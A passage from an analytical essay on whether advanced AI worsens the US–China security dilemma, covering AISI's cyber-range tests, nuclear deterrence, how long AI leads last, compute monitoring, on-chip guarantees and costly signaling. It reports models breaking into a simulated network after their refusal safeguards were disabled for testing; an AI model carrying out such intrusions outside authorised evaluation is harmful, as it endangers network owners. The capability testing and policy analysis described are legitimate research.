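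Comparing $168 with the cost of five months' work doesn't show that offense has an overwhelming advantage, because Zero Energy's defenses were almost entirely passive. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start. The network was small and had no real users. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, though that limitation matters less between states, since a government could probably obtain or build a model without them.

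The test's most important limitation is that it had no security team. A model that succeeds three times in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time, provided that nobody notices the failures. On a monitored network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acknowledged that the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

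Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A company could run GPT-6.2 Astra against a copy of its own network twelve times for about $2,000 and see how it got in. If the model tended to take the same routes each time, closing them would remove most of what an attacker with the same model could find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theoretical model, this overlap between what attackers and defenders find favors defense.

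Defenders still have to repair the flaws they find. Haigh advised organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't scan or patch. He conceded that none of this advice was new, which suggests that many organizations have not followed it. If AI makes flaws easy for everyone to find but busy staff and aging equipment still delay repairs, attackers will have the advantage until repairs speed up. AISI's tests measured only the attacker's side, so they can't show how long that would take.

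For now, the evidence suggests that offense has the advantage against networks that nobody is actively defending. Since the same model can find flaws for either side, an observer would struggle to tell offensive tools from defensive ones. These are the features of Jervis's doubly dangerous world. The danger is smaller than in 1914, though, because breaking into a network does not capture territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Erik Gartzke's argument that easy attack in cyberspace can even support defense on the ground. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon similarly suggests that if each side suspects the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work, which may make starting a war less attractive. He adds that if only one side could remove intruders from its own systems while disabling its rival's, it could gain a large advantage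 in conventional war, at least temporarily.

AISI could settle much of this by rerunning Zero Energy against defenders with different budgets, including some who had already used the same model to find and fix weaknesses, and measuring how much the attacker had to spend for a 50% chance of success. Dividing the attacker's cost by the defender's budget would give the ratio Glaser and Kaufmann defined. If the attacker's cost grew faster than the defender's budget, more spending would favor defense.

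### Whether AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

Fearon doubts that AI could free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, partly for reasons from computer science. To find mobile launchers and submarines, a state must combine signals from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture. Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argues that there is too little information and too much complexity for any computer to do this well enough for a disarming strike. The rival can make the task harder by adding decoys. Fearon also cites a RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon on the physical and computational limits that even superintelligent machines would face.

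Destroying all of a state's hidden launchers is hard even with a high success rate against each one. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each, and it could not know whether it had that rate without a rehearsal.

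An attacker might try to disable the rival's command system instead. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States can make such an attack harder by keeping critical systems off outside networks and protecting orders with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably lacks the conditions that make heavier investment favor the defender in their other cases. Fearon points out that an attacker can also avoid the defenses in ways besides smuggling bombs. A hypersonic missile can change course unpredictably. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. One of Fearon's colleagues has suggested that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United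 States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

The argument applies only to states that have prepared their forces to survive an attack. AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a state that had not adapted. Fearon expects such a state to respond, but concedes that its response could be costly or dangerous. For example, loading a missile's targets in advance would protect the missile from interference after launch but leave leaders with less control. Even then, he thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

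The threat of nuclear retaliation does not protect everything a state cares about. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state with better AI could still back down in a crisis over something that mattered more to its rival. Contests over places such as Taiwan would therefore remain dangerous.

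Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do, so even a mistaken fear could lead to a preventive attack. This conflicts with Lieber's finding that beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage have had little effect on the likelihood of war. Lieber's history makes a preventive attack seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out a panic over AI, because only one of his four cases, the arrival of nuclear weapons, involved a technology with comparable stakes.

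Fearon's evidence suggests that defense has the advantage between two well-prepared nuclear powers, at least for their own survival. If they rely on submarines that nobody can find, they come close to Jervis's doubly stable world. AI would move them away from that world if it let one side track the submarines, especially if the same sensors and software also had harmless uses. Each government could measure this risk by having search teams hunt its own submarines and mobile launchers with the best AI available, and recording how many they lost track of. It would be reluctant to publish the result, though, because its rival could learn from a poor one where to look. Even good measurements might therefore reassure only the government that made them.

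### How long a lead would last

A lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can turn a better model into something the rival can't undo, such as a working missile defense, before the rival catches up. A six-month lead would be enough if this took six weeks, but not if it took three years.

On the tests above, leads between American firms were short. In April 2026 Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, and by May AISI had seen an OpenAI model complete it at the same rate. But a short lead can make a large difference to particular tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. A state one model generation behind might therefore be unable to do something its rival could do reliably.

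These results provide little evidence about the gap between the United States and China, because AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models. The institute plans to test systems from other companies. If these included the best Chinese models and models that anyone can download, the date each first solved the network would directly measure its lag. Other tests would still be needed, since a developer could catch up on hacking while remaining behind on weapons research.

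The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would lengthen a lead. If a state six months ahead doubled the speed of its research and its rival did not, a year later the rival would be 18 months of work behind, measured at the old pace. If both doubled their speed, the rival would still be six months of work behind, but it could reach the leader's current position in three months.

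If AI progress were accelerating itself in this way, its doubling time should keep getting shorter. AISI reported in May that results on software tasks implied that the length of task models can complete had doubled consistently every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as its rival can. That is very fast growth, but the constant doubling time does not suggest a runaway. In December, AISI reported that progress on cyberattacks had been faster since April, and saw no sign that it would slow. That could be an early sign of a runaway or a burst of progress in one field.

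The time needed to use a lead is harder to measure. Fearon expects delays even after AI produces a brilliant design, because people must still build factories, set up production and train soldiers to use the result. Mueller assumes that integrating advanced AI into major economies and militaries will take more than a few years. He wrote in 2025, before AI systems broke into Zero Energy, and he expected AI capable of improving itself no earlier than the 2030s. Software needs no factories, so a lead in hacking might be usable within days. To be decisive, however, the hacking would have to do lasting damage before the rival recovered or retaliated.

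Rivals do not always catch up quickly with the first countries to adopt a general-purpose technology. Industrialization, for example, brought its early adopters lasting domination. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes how Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than four-fifths of the world's land.

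But the countries Europe colonized had no nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right about retaliation, an AI lead could make a country richer and more influential for decades without letting it impose its will on China or the United States. Countries would still have reason to compete for that lead.

If a lead lasts only months but takes years to use, a state that falls behind has time to respond, as it does in Jervis's worlds where defense has the advantage. If AI research speeds itself up so much that a rival can't catch up at any price, the cost ratio stops being useful, because no amount of defensive spending would be enough. Analysts could tell which case is becoming more likely from the lag on a wide range of tests, the doubling time, and the time between a model's first success at a military task and the first unit that can rely on it. Governments would probably keep that last interval secret.

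### Why AI has no single balance

Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, and it makes little sense to ask whether a technology that general favors attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly write that an offense-defense balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. In their model, with the same software and the same rivals, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends only on how much each side invests.

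Fearon guesses that AI will favor defense in conventional land war, because it will make weapons more accurate and attackers have to cross open ground. But he also credits drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helping Ukraine stop Russian advances. An analyst might class drones as offensive weapons from the first war alone and as defensive weapons from the second. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use measures derived from Glaser and Kaufmann to study drones in a hypothetical Chinese attack on Taiwan. They conclude that drones could help Taiwan by increasing the attacker's losses and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them during a war and train its forces to use them. None of these conditions concerns the drone itself, which is consistent with Lieber's argument.

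Cheaper defense may also fail to calm a crisis. Scharre fears that each side will automate more of its forces to keep up with the other's speed, until battles move faster than commanders can follow. He compares this to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading, but no higher authority can halt fighting between states. If the fastest side could win in the first few minutes, each would have a reason to move early even though defending cost less than attacking. The same technology would then favor defense on one of Jervis's two questions and attack on the other.

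The effect on cooperation also depends on who the attacker is. Fearon's greatest concern is that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If releasing a dangerous pathogen became much easier than protecting people from it, offense would have a large advantage, but the United States and China would be on the same side. He thinks they may come to share an interest in controlling such capabilities, as Washington and Moscow did in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that control will be harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because the same biological research brings enormous benefits and would be hard for outsiders to monitor.

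An AI system's success at one military task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. A model's ability to take over a test network for $168 doesn't show that it can find a submarine. Some people who expect superintelligence argue that one system could change all these balances at once, by breaking into a rival's networks, finding its submarines and designing better weapons in the same month. That is possible, but it would require several separate advances at about the same time. A government could therefore have good reason to repair its networks urgently while still trusting its nuclear deterrent.

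## Can threatening AI work be told from harmless AI work?

According to Jervis, rivals can largely escape the security dilemma if they can tell each other's offensive arms from defensive ones. But companies build the leading AI models and sell them mainly to civilians, so a government that photographs a rival's new data center does not know whether the site does any military work, let alone whether that work is offensive. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that observers must be able to tell military from civilian AI before they can use Jervis's distinction. Hickey was working at OpenAI when he wrote the paper.

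### Why some technologies are easier to monitor

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies with both military and civilian uses by two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. It is high when the military version looks different, comes from different factories, is kept in different places and takes a long time to make from the civilian one. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky for the state that allows it, because someone sent to count armed drones could also find weak points in other drones or learn how quickly a factory could switch to war production.

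| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Main obstacle to an agreement | Example | What states did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Neither is serious | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Agreed limits and checked them by satellite |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Detecting cheating | Making nuclear fuel | Accepted intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Protecting secrets | Warships in 1922 | Agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence services |
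| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Both at once | Biotechnology since the 1950s, cyber weapons | Reached almost no agreements |

Long-range missiles were once hard to tell from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on the missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. Washington asked to inspect both programs and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars give more of the credit to better satellites.

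Biotechnology is the opposite case. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international inspection. Daley adds that ordinary political disputes also helped defeat the attempt to create one.

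Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the bottom row, which they call the "dead zone". Inspectors would have to look deep in a system's code for signs of a military purpose, and a state that let them do so might expose both its weapons and its companies' products. They think the obstacles to limiting AI are insurmountable and suggest that states agree on rules of behavior instead. But a state could then respond only after a rival had broken the rules.

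Their historical evidence is stronger than this forecast. They studied 24 weapons technologies, some in two periods, for a total of 29 cases, but only five of those are in the dead zone. They also left out technologies that merely support weapons, and AI, which they describe as an enabling technology, arguably belongs in that group. In their appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but warn that including such technologies would exaggerate the effect of technology, because states had little to gain from limiting them. States that feared losing control of superintelligence would have much more to gain from limiting AI.

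One of their cases suggests that physical access alone would not be enough to tell threatening AI work from harmless AI work. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had the right to enter German factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. There were 7,000 factories in the country. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery intended for war production, and often could not. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work. A cluster of AI chips is more like that machinery than like a missile silo, because it too has both military and civilian uses.

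### What an outsider can see at each level

Hickey goes through AI development in stages and estimates how easily military work can be told from civilian work at each. The table combines his ratings with what an outsider could observe.

| Level | Distinguishability | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data and algorithms | Low to very low | Published research | Training data and most methods |
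| Chips and data centers | Low to medium | Buildings, power use, heat, purchases of equipment | What the chips are computing |
| Model capabilities | Falls as models become more general | How released models perform | Unreleased models and later changes |
| Use in software | Medium | The product on sale | Who is using it, and for what |
| Use in weapons | High | The weapon's design, tests and location | Which model runs inside it |
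| Deployment | Depends on how far military and civilian systems diverge | Specialized military systems | Civilian advances that armies adopt |

Chips and data centers are the most promising place to look. Training a leading model takes a great deal of electricity and cooling, which satellites and other sensors can detect. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make, and ASML has few customers. But none of this reveals the purpose of the work, because a cluster that models the climate can also run simulations for military planners. Hickey points out that many weapons use older, sturdier chips, so a stock of the newest ones is not strong evidence of a weapons program. The newest chips might still be used for intelligence analysis or weapons research.

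Chinese companies also do some of their AI work by using data centers abroad remotely. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote use could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. An observer who watched only Chinese territory would miss that share.

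Trained models are harder to classify. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could help battlefield medics, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small specialized dataset, costs far less than the original training, so a state can adapt a civilian model cheaply and secretly. The finished model is a fairly small set of files, which someone can copy or move without satellites detecting it.

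Weapons are easier to judge than AI because their hardware limits what they can do. Hickey recounts that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defense system in the Black Sea. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles, such as Iran's, but would have done little against Russia's. This limit made the American explanation believable. A more general AI that could track medium-range missiles might also learn to track longer-range ones, although the interceptors would still need new hardware.

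For deployment, Hickey suggests comparing civilian and military progress. If an *x* percent improvement in civilian models brings a *y* percent improvement in military capability, a ratio *y*/*x* close to 1 means civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. He judged the ratio low in 2024 because models were too unreliable for most military work. For hacking, it now looks much higher, since GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, took over AISI's hardest test network.

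### Judging by size instead of purpose

Whether an outsider needs to know the purpose of AI work depends on the danger. To limit AI in weapons, governments have to tell military systems from civilian ones, and the dead zone is a serious obstacle. If they fear losing control of a superintelligence, it doesn't matter whether an army or a software company trains it. They need to tell large training runs from small ones, and size is easier to observe than purpose.

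The naval treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, so nobody had to determine what a particular battleship was for. An AI agreement could likewise set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which states must declare a training run or may not carry it out. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 paper on enforcing such agreements, explains that the threshold can be set in total operations or operations per second, and that the parties must specify which kinds of chip to track.

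A rule about size restricts large civilian projects along with dangerous ones, which is why Hickey calls compute a coarse tool. It also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a run just under the threshold could do what once took eight times as much computing. Daley adds that models can gain abilities after training by using more computing on each answer, so the agreement would have to change what it measures as the technology changed.

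### Who owns the technology

Technology alone doesn't explain why governments fear some countries' chips more than others'. Taiwan has long dominated advanced chipmaking, yet this worries American officials much less than China's progress does. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, suggests that officials also consider how far a country's private firms must serve the state and how closely its civilian industry is tied to the military. Where both ties are strong, outsiders have little reason to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian.

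Kot traces how American export policy followed these perceptions:

- Under Mao, American officials saw no meaningful line between China's civilian and military economies and kept up a near-total embargo until 1971.
- From the 1980s to the 2000s, private business grew and state firms gained autonomy, and the United States relaxed its controls. In the 1990s it let civilian buyers in China import computers up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license, while military buyers needed one above 2,000.
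- Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese state tightened its hold on business and promoted "military-civil fusion", and American controls widened. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations on the US Entity List for supporting the Chinese military rose from 132 to 712.

In October 2022 Washington went further and restricted advanced chips for all buyers in China. A rule issued in November 2026 applies the same logic abroad. It requires licenses for chips going to data centers that supply significant computing to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest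 products to online shoppers. American officials evidently think they can recognize a few harmless uses, but they judge everything else by ownership.

Even ownership can be hard to interpret. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor company Hesai from its list of Chinese military companies after they sued. Some analysts think the Pentagon had evidence but did not want to reveal classified intelligence in court.

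Kot acknowledges that hostility may have caused both the export controls and the belief that China's civilian firms serve its army, which would weaken the thesis. This would fit the 1980s, when Washington wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold it military equipment, so the line between civilian and military hardly mattered. Kot also studies only how Americans see China. Some scholars think the United States has blended its civilian and defense industries more deeply than China has, and Chinese strategists modeled military-civil fusion partly on the American example. Officials in Beijing could therefore find it as hard to separate OpenAI's work from the Pentagon's as Washington finds it to separate Alibaba's from the Chinese military's.

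### Is safety work a kind of defense?

An informal forum post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, instead treats research that makes AI more powerful as offense and research that keeps AI under control as defense. Jervis's four worlds then depend on whether investing in power or in safety brings more strategic advantage, and on whether outsiders can see which one an organization is investing in. The post places AI in the doubly dangerous world, where investing in power brings more advantage and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Its author says the analogy feels weak.

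Threatening AI work is hard to tell from harmless work partly because the same experiments can serve both. An organization can also fake a concern for safety, since merely looking careful can bring it recruits, partnerships and public support.

Comparing safety research to a fort has a deeper problem too, because a fort protects its owner from a rival, whereas safety research protects people from the AI itself. Jervis suggested asking which side would still want a weapon if the other had none. A peaceful state and an aggressor would both still want safety research, since a state that plans to dominate others needs an AI that obeys. Heavy safety spending is therefore poor evidence that a state means no harm. It is better evidence that its leaders fear losing control of AI, and joint restraint on superintelligence depends on each side believing that the other has this fear. The spending is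 only useful as evidence if a rival can verify it.

### The cost of letting inspectors in

If outsiders can't see enough, governments might let inspectors in, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains that inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

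An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a monitor to catch serious cheating in time. Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties of a technology that make this harder. When its uses are hard to tell apart, the monitor needs more access, and when it is widely integrated, the state can safely allow less. Nuclear fuel plants need close inspection, but a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so the state can safely allow it. Biotechnology also needs close inspection, but the state can safely allow only limited access.

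In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty from a change of leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspection, while those that had relied on informal understandings may put them in writing with only light monitoring.

### Three inspections or seven

The test ban negotiations of 1963 show how governments argue over *M*. They could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake by seismograph, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that no technical expert had derived either number. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The talks also stalled over other matters, and the treaty signed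 later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

As a simplified example, suppose that seismologists record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, that five are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test. Three visits would find at least one test 28 percent of the time, and seven would do so 55 percent of the time. Which of these chances is enough depends on how much a government would lose if it missed a test and how much a rival would fear being caught, and seismology can't settle that. Each extra visit would also give the inspectors another chance to spy.

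A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but during the debate over a nuclear test ban, nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Daley says that opponents could use this doubt against the ban by making the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treating any remaining possibility of undetected cheating as disqualifying. He expects the same argument over AI, about how large a secret training run an inspector must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

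### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that satellites and automated analysis can ease the trade-off by checking more while intruding less, but argues that a rival can also use the tools that find a forbidden training run to draw conclusions from harmless data. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is, or how fast it could expand in a crisis. The rival can also store the data and analyze it again later with better AI.

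Better analysis lowers both *M*, the access the monitor needs, and *S*, the access the inspected state can tolerate, because each piece of access reveals more. Suppose that at first the monitor needs 6 units of access and the inspected state can tolerate 7, so a deal is possible. If better analysis cuts these figures to 4 and 3, a deal is no longer possible, even though monitoring has improved.

Daley thinks the fear of spying can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts its data, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

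He doesn't give a measured example, and the missile limits of the 1970s show that better monitoring can also help. Satellites watched silos without anyone's permission, so a state had no data to withhold. The danger he describes arises when the monitor depends on information that the inspected state can refuse to give. Satellites can find a large data center, but inspectors can't tell what it is computing unless someone lets them in or shares the records.

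Daley's test case is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which would give each side warning but leave both free to continue. He thinks both could want this if neither expected a small lead to last. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would gain nothing by giving warning. How long a leader expects its lead to last therefore affects whether it would admit inspectors.

He recommends that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what they collected and kept, a property he calls filterability. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but that nobody knows whether a system could do this against a hostile government. He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions become fixed. Experts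 did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which he thinks is too slow for AI.

### Chips that report on themselves

Some engineers hope that AI chips could do the work of inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work and issue a signed statement, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the data or the code. This could raise *S*, because the inspected state would disclose little beyond that statement. A more ambitious version would prevent the chip from doing forbidden work.

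Rivals would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards, so China would have reason to suspect an American design. One solution is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their results differ. Someone would also have to oversee production, track chips from the factory, and register the many existing chips that lack the device.

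They suggest examining one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The chance would be about 10 percent for 100 altered chips and more than 99 percent for 5,000. Random checks would therefore work best against a secret training project, which needs many chips. They would do little to stop a thief from copying a finished model, which may take only one altered chip.

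Telling attack from defense is much harder. Aarne and Petrie imagine military drones with chips that could prove the drones would not carry out offensive missions, but they count this among their most speculative ideas. A chip would have difficulty even detecting that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools a treaty most needs are still in research and development, including on-chip meters that count operations, proofs of what a training run did, and built-in off-switches. The tools that are nearly ready mostly support monitoring or administrative enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be harder for Washington and Beijing to solve than the technical ones.

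Chips can already report their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this method to show that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

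Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began offering a location check as an optional update in 2025. Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its system, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Nvidia will also send people to check the chips' locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for companies that refuse.

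The system helps American officials enforce American export rules, so it isn't a model for mutual inspection. Beijing has objected that such features could let American agencies collect data or control chips remotely. XTB's *A New Era for Nvidia's Chips* (2025) describes this claim as unconfirmed. Both governments would need to examine the design of a joint system, and the system would have to report to both.

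### What a rival could check in late 2026

| Claim | Could a rival check it? |
| --- | --- |
| This chip is in the country where its owner says it is | Yes, if the chip supports the test and the owner cooperates |
| This site is a large computing center | Usually, from satellite images and power use |
| This released model can do a particular task | Yes, by testing it, though a failed test does not prove that the model lacks the ability |
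| This declared training run stayed below a compute threshold | Only by trusting the operator's records |
| Nobody is carrying out a large undeclared run | Partly, but runs spread over many sites or rented abroad could escape notice |
| This data center does no military work | Not without access that would probably expose other secrets |
| This model will be used only for defense | No |

The claims range from places and quantities near the top to purposes at the bottom. Washington and Beijing could at most start with a register of large data centers and chips, backed by location checks and satellite images, unless they also placed chips in escrow. The register would give each side some warning of a rapid build-up. It would not show that a declared cluster was being used as its owner said, so it could not by itself support a ban on training superintelligence.

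Other countries would have to take part, because Chinese companies rent computing abroad. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These records could help reveal a hidden cluster if Malaysia shared them with both powers.

Detection speed matters as much as accuracy. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A state needs time to respond before its rival finishes, so an accurate register that inspectors update once a year might still reveal a violation too late. Monitors would have to collect evidence during training, and the on-chip meters that could supply it without exposing the rest of the work are still in development.

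## Can a state prove that it means no harm?

Inspectors could count a rival's chips and data centers, but they could not learn from the count how its government means to use the AI. A government can offer some evidence of its intentions by giving something up. Doing so is a costly signal if a state with other intentions would find the sacrifice too great to make.

### What a greedy state would refuse to give up

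Suppose that being trusted is worth 25 units to any state, because a rival that trusts it will stop arming against it. The state can earn that trust by scrapping its offensive arms. A security seeker would lose 10 units by doing so, since it gives up some protection. A greedy state would lose 40, since it also gives up the chance to expand. The security seeker gains 15 on balance and disarms, while the greedy state would lose 15 and keeps its arms, so the rival can tell them apart.

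Glaser relies on this difference when he argues that a state's choice of arms can reveal its motives. More generally, Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for joint cooperation.

In Kydd's model, two states interact twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is a security seeker, with the preferences of the stag hunt, or a greedy state, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. The stakes can be lower in the first round than in the second. Yoder and Haynes (2020) illustrate the game with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A security seeker gets 2 from joint cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other side, 0 from joint defection and −1 from being exploited. A greedy state gets 1 from joint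 cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other side, and its other payoffs are the same.

With these payoffs, a security seeker in a single round should cooperate only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other state is a security seeker too. If each side puts the chance at only 20 percent, both would defect. Adding an opening round with half the stakes changes this. Over both rounds, a security seeker can expect 0.2 if it opens by cooperating and 0.1 if it opens by defecting. The figures are reversed for a greedy state. So only security seekers cooperate in the opening round, which lets two of them recognize each other and cooperate in the second round, where the stakes are higher.

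The stakes in the opening round must be high enough that a greedy state will not cooperate just to set up a later betrayal, but low enough that a security seeker will risk cooperating. The table gives the range of stakes that meets both conditions for these payoffs.

| Each side's estimate that the other is a security seeker | Lowest opening stakes that a greedy state won't fake | Highest opening stakes that a security seeker will risk |
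| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent | 60 percent of the later stakes | 150 percent |
| 20 percent | 40 percent | 67 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 11 percent |

Kydd concluded that a suitable opening always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. The table is consistent with this, but the range of suitable stakes almost disappears when trust is very low, and no government can measure stakes to within one percentage point.

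Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having people play it as a game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, players with peaceful preferences recognized each other best when the opening stakes were intermediate, but the effect was much smaller than he expected. Even the most convincing signals left players with considerable doubt, and pairs who would both have preferred to cooperate often competed. Low initial trust also did more damage than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but may describe how people behave. Leaders with expert advisers might do better than laboratory players, or they might be more suspicious because they have more to lose.

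### The danger of looking harmless

A state that disarms to prove its good faith may become easier to attack. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that defensive realists underestimate this problem. If offense has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive arms puts itself at risk. If defense has a large advantage, even greedy states buy defensive arms, so a peaceful state must make very large concessions to stand out. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives safely only when observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. He applies this to the British-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies.

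Advanced AI does not meet Montgomery's conditions. A general-purpose model is useful for both attack and defense, so a state can't show its motives by building only defensive models.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why peaceful intentions are harder to signal than a willingness to fight. A leader who sincerely threatens war in public loses nothing by doing so, because only a bluffer will have to back down. But a state that sincerely cuts its forces is weaker against everyone. If the United States held back its AI programs to reassure China, it would also have less protection against Russia. Sincere governments therefore tend to offer small gestures, which insincere ones can copy with little risk.

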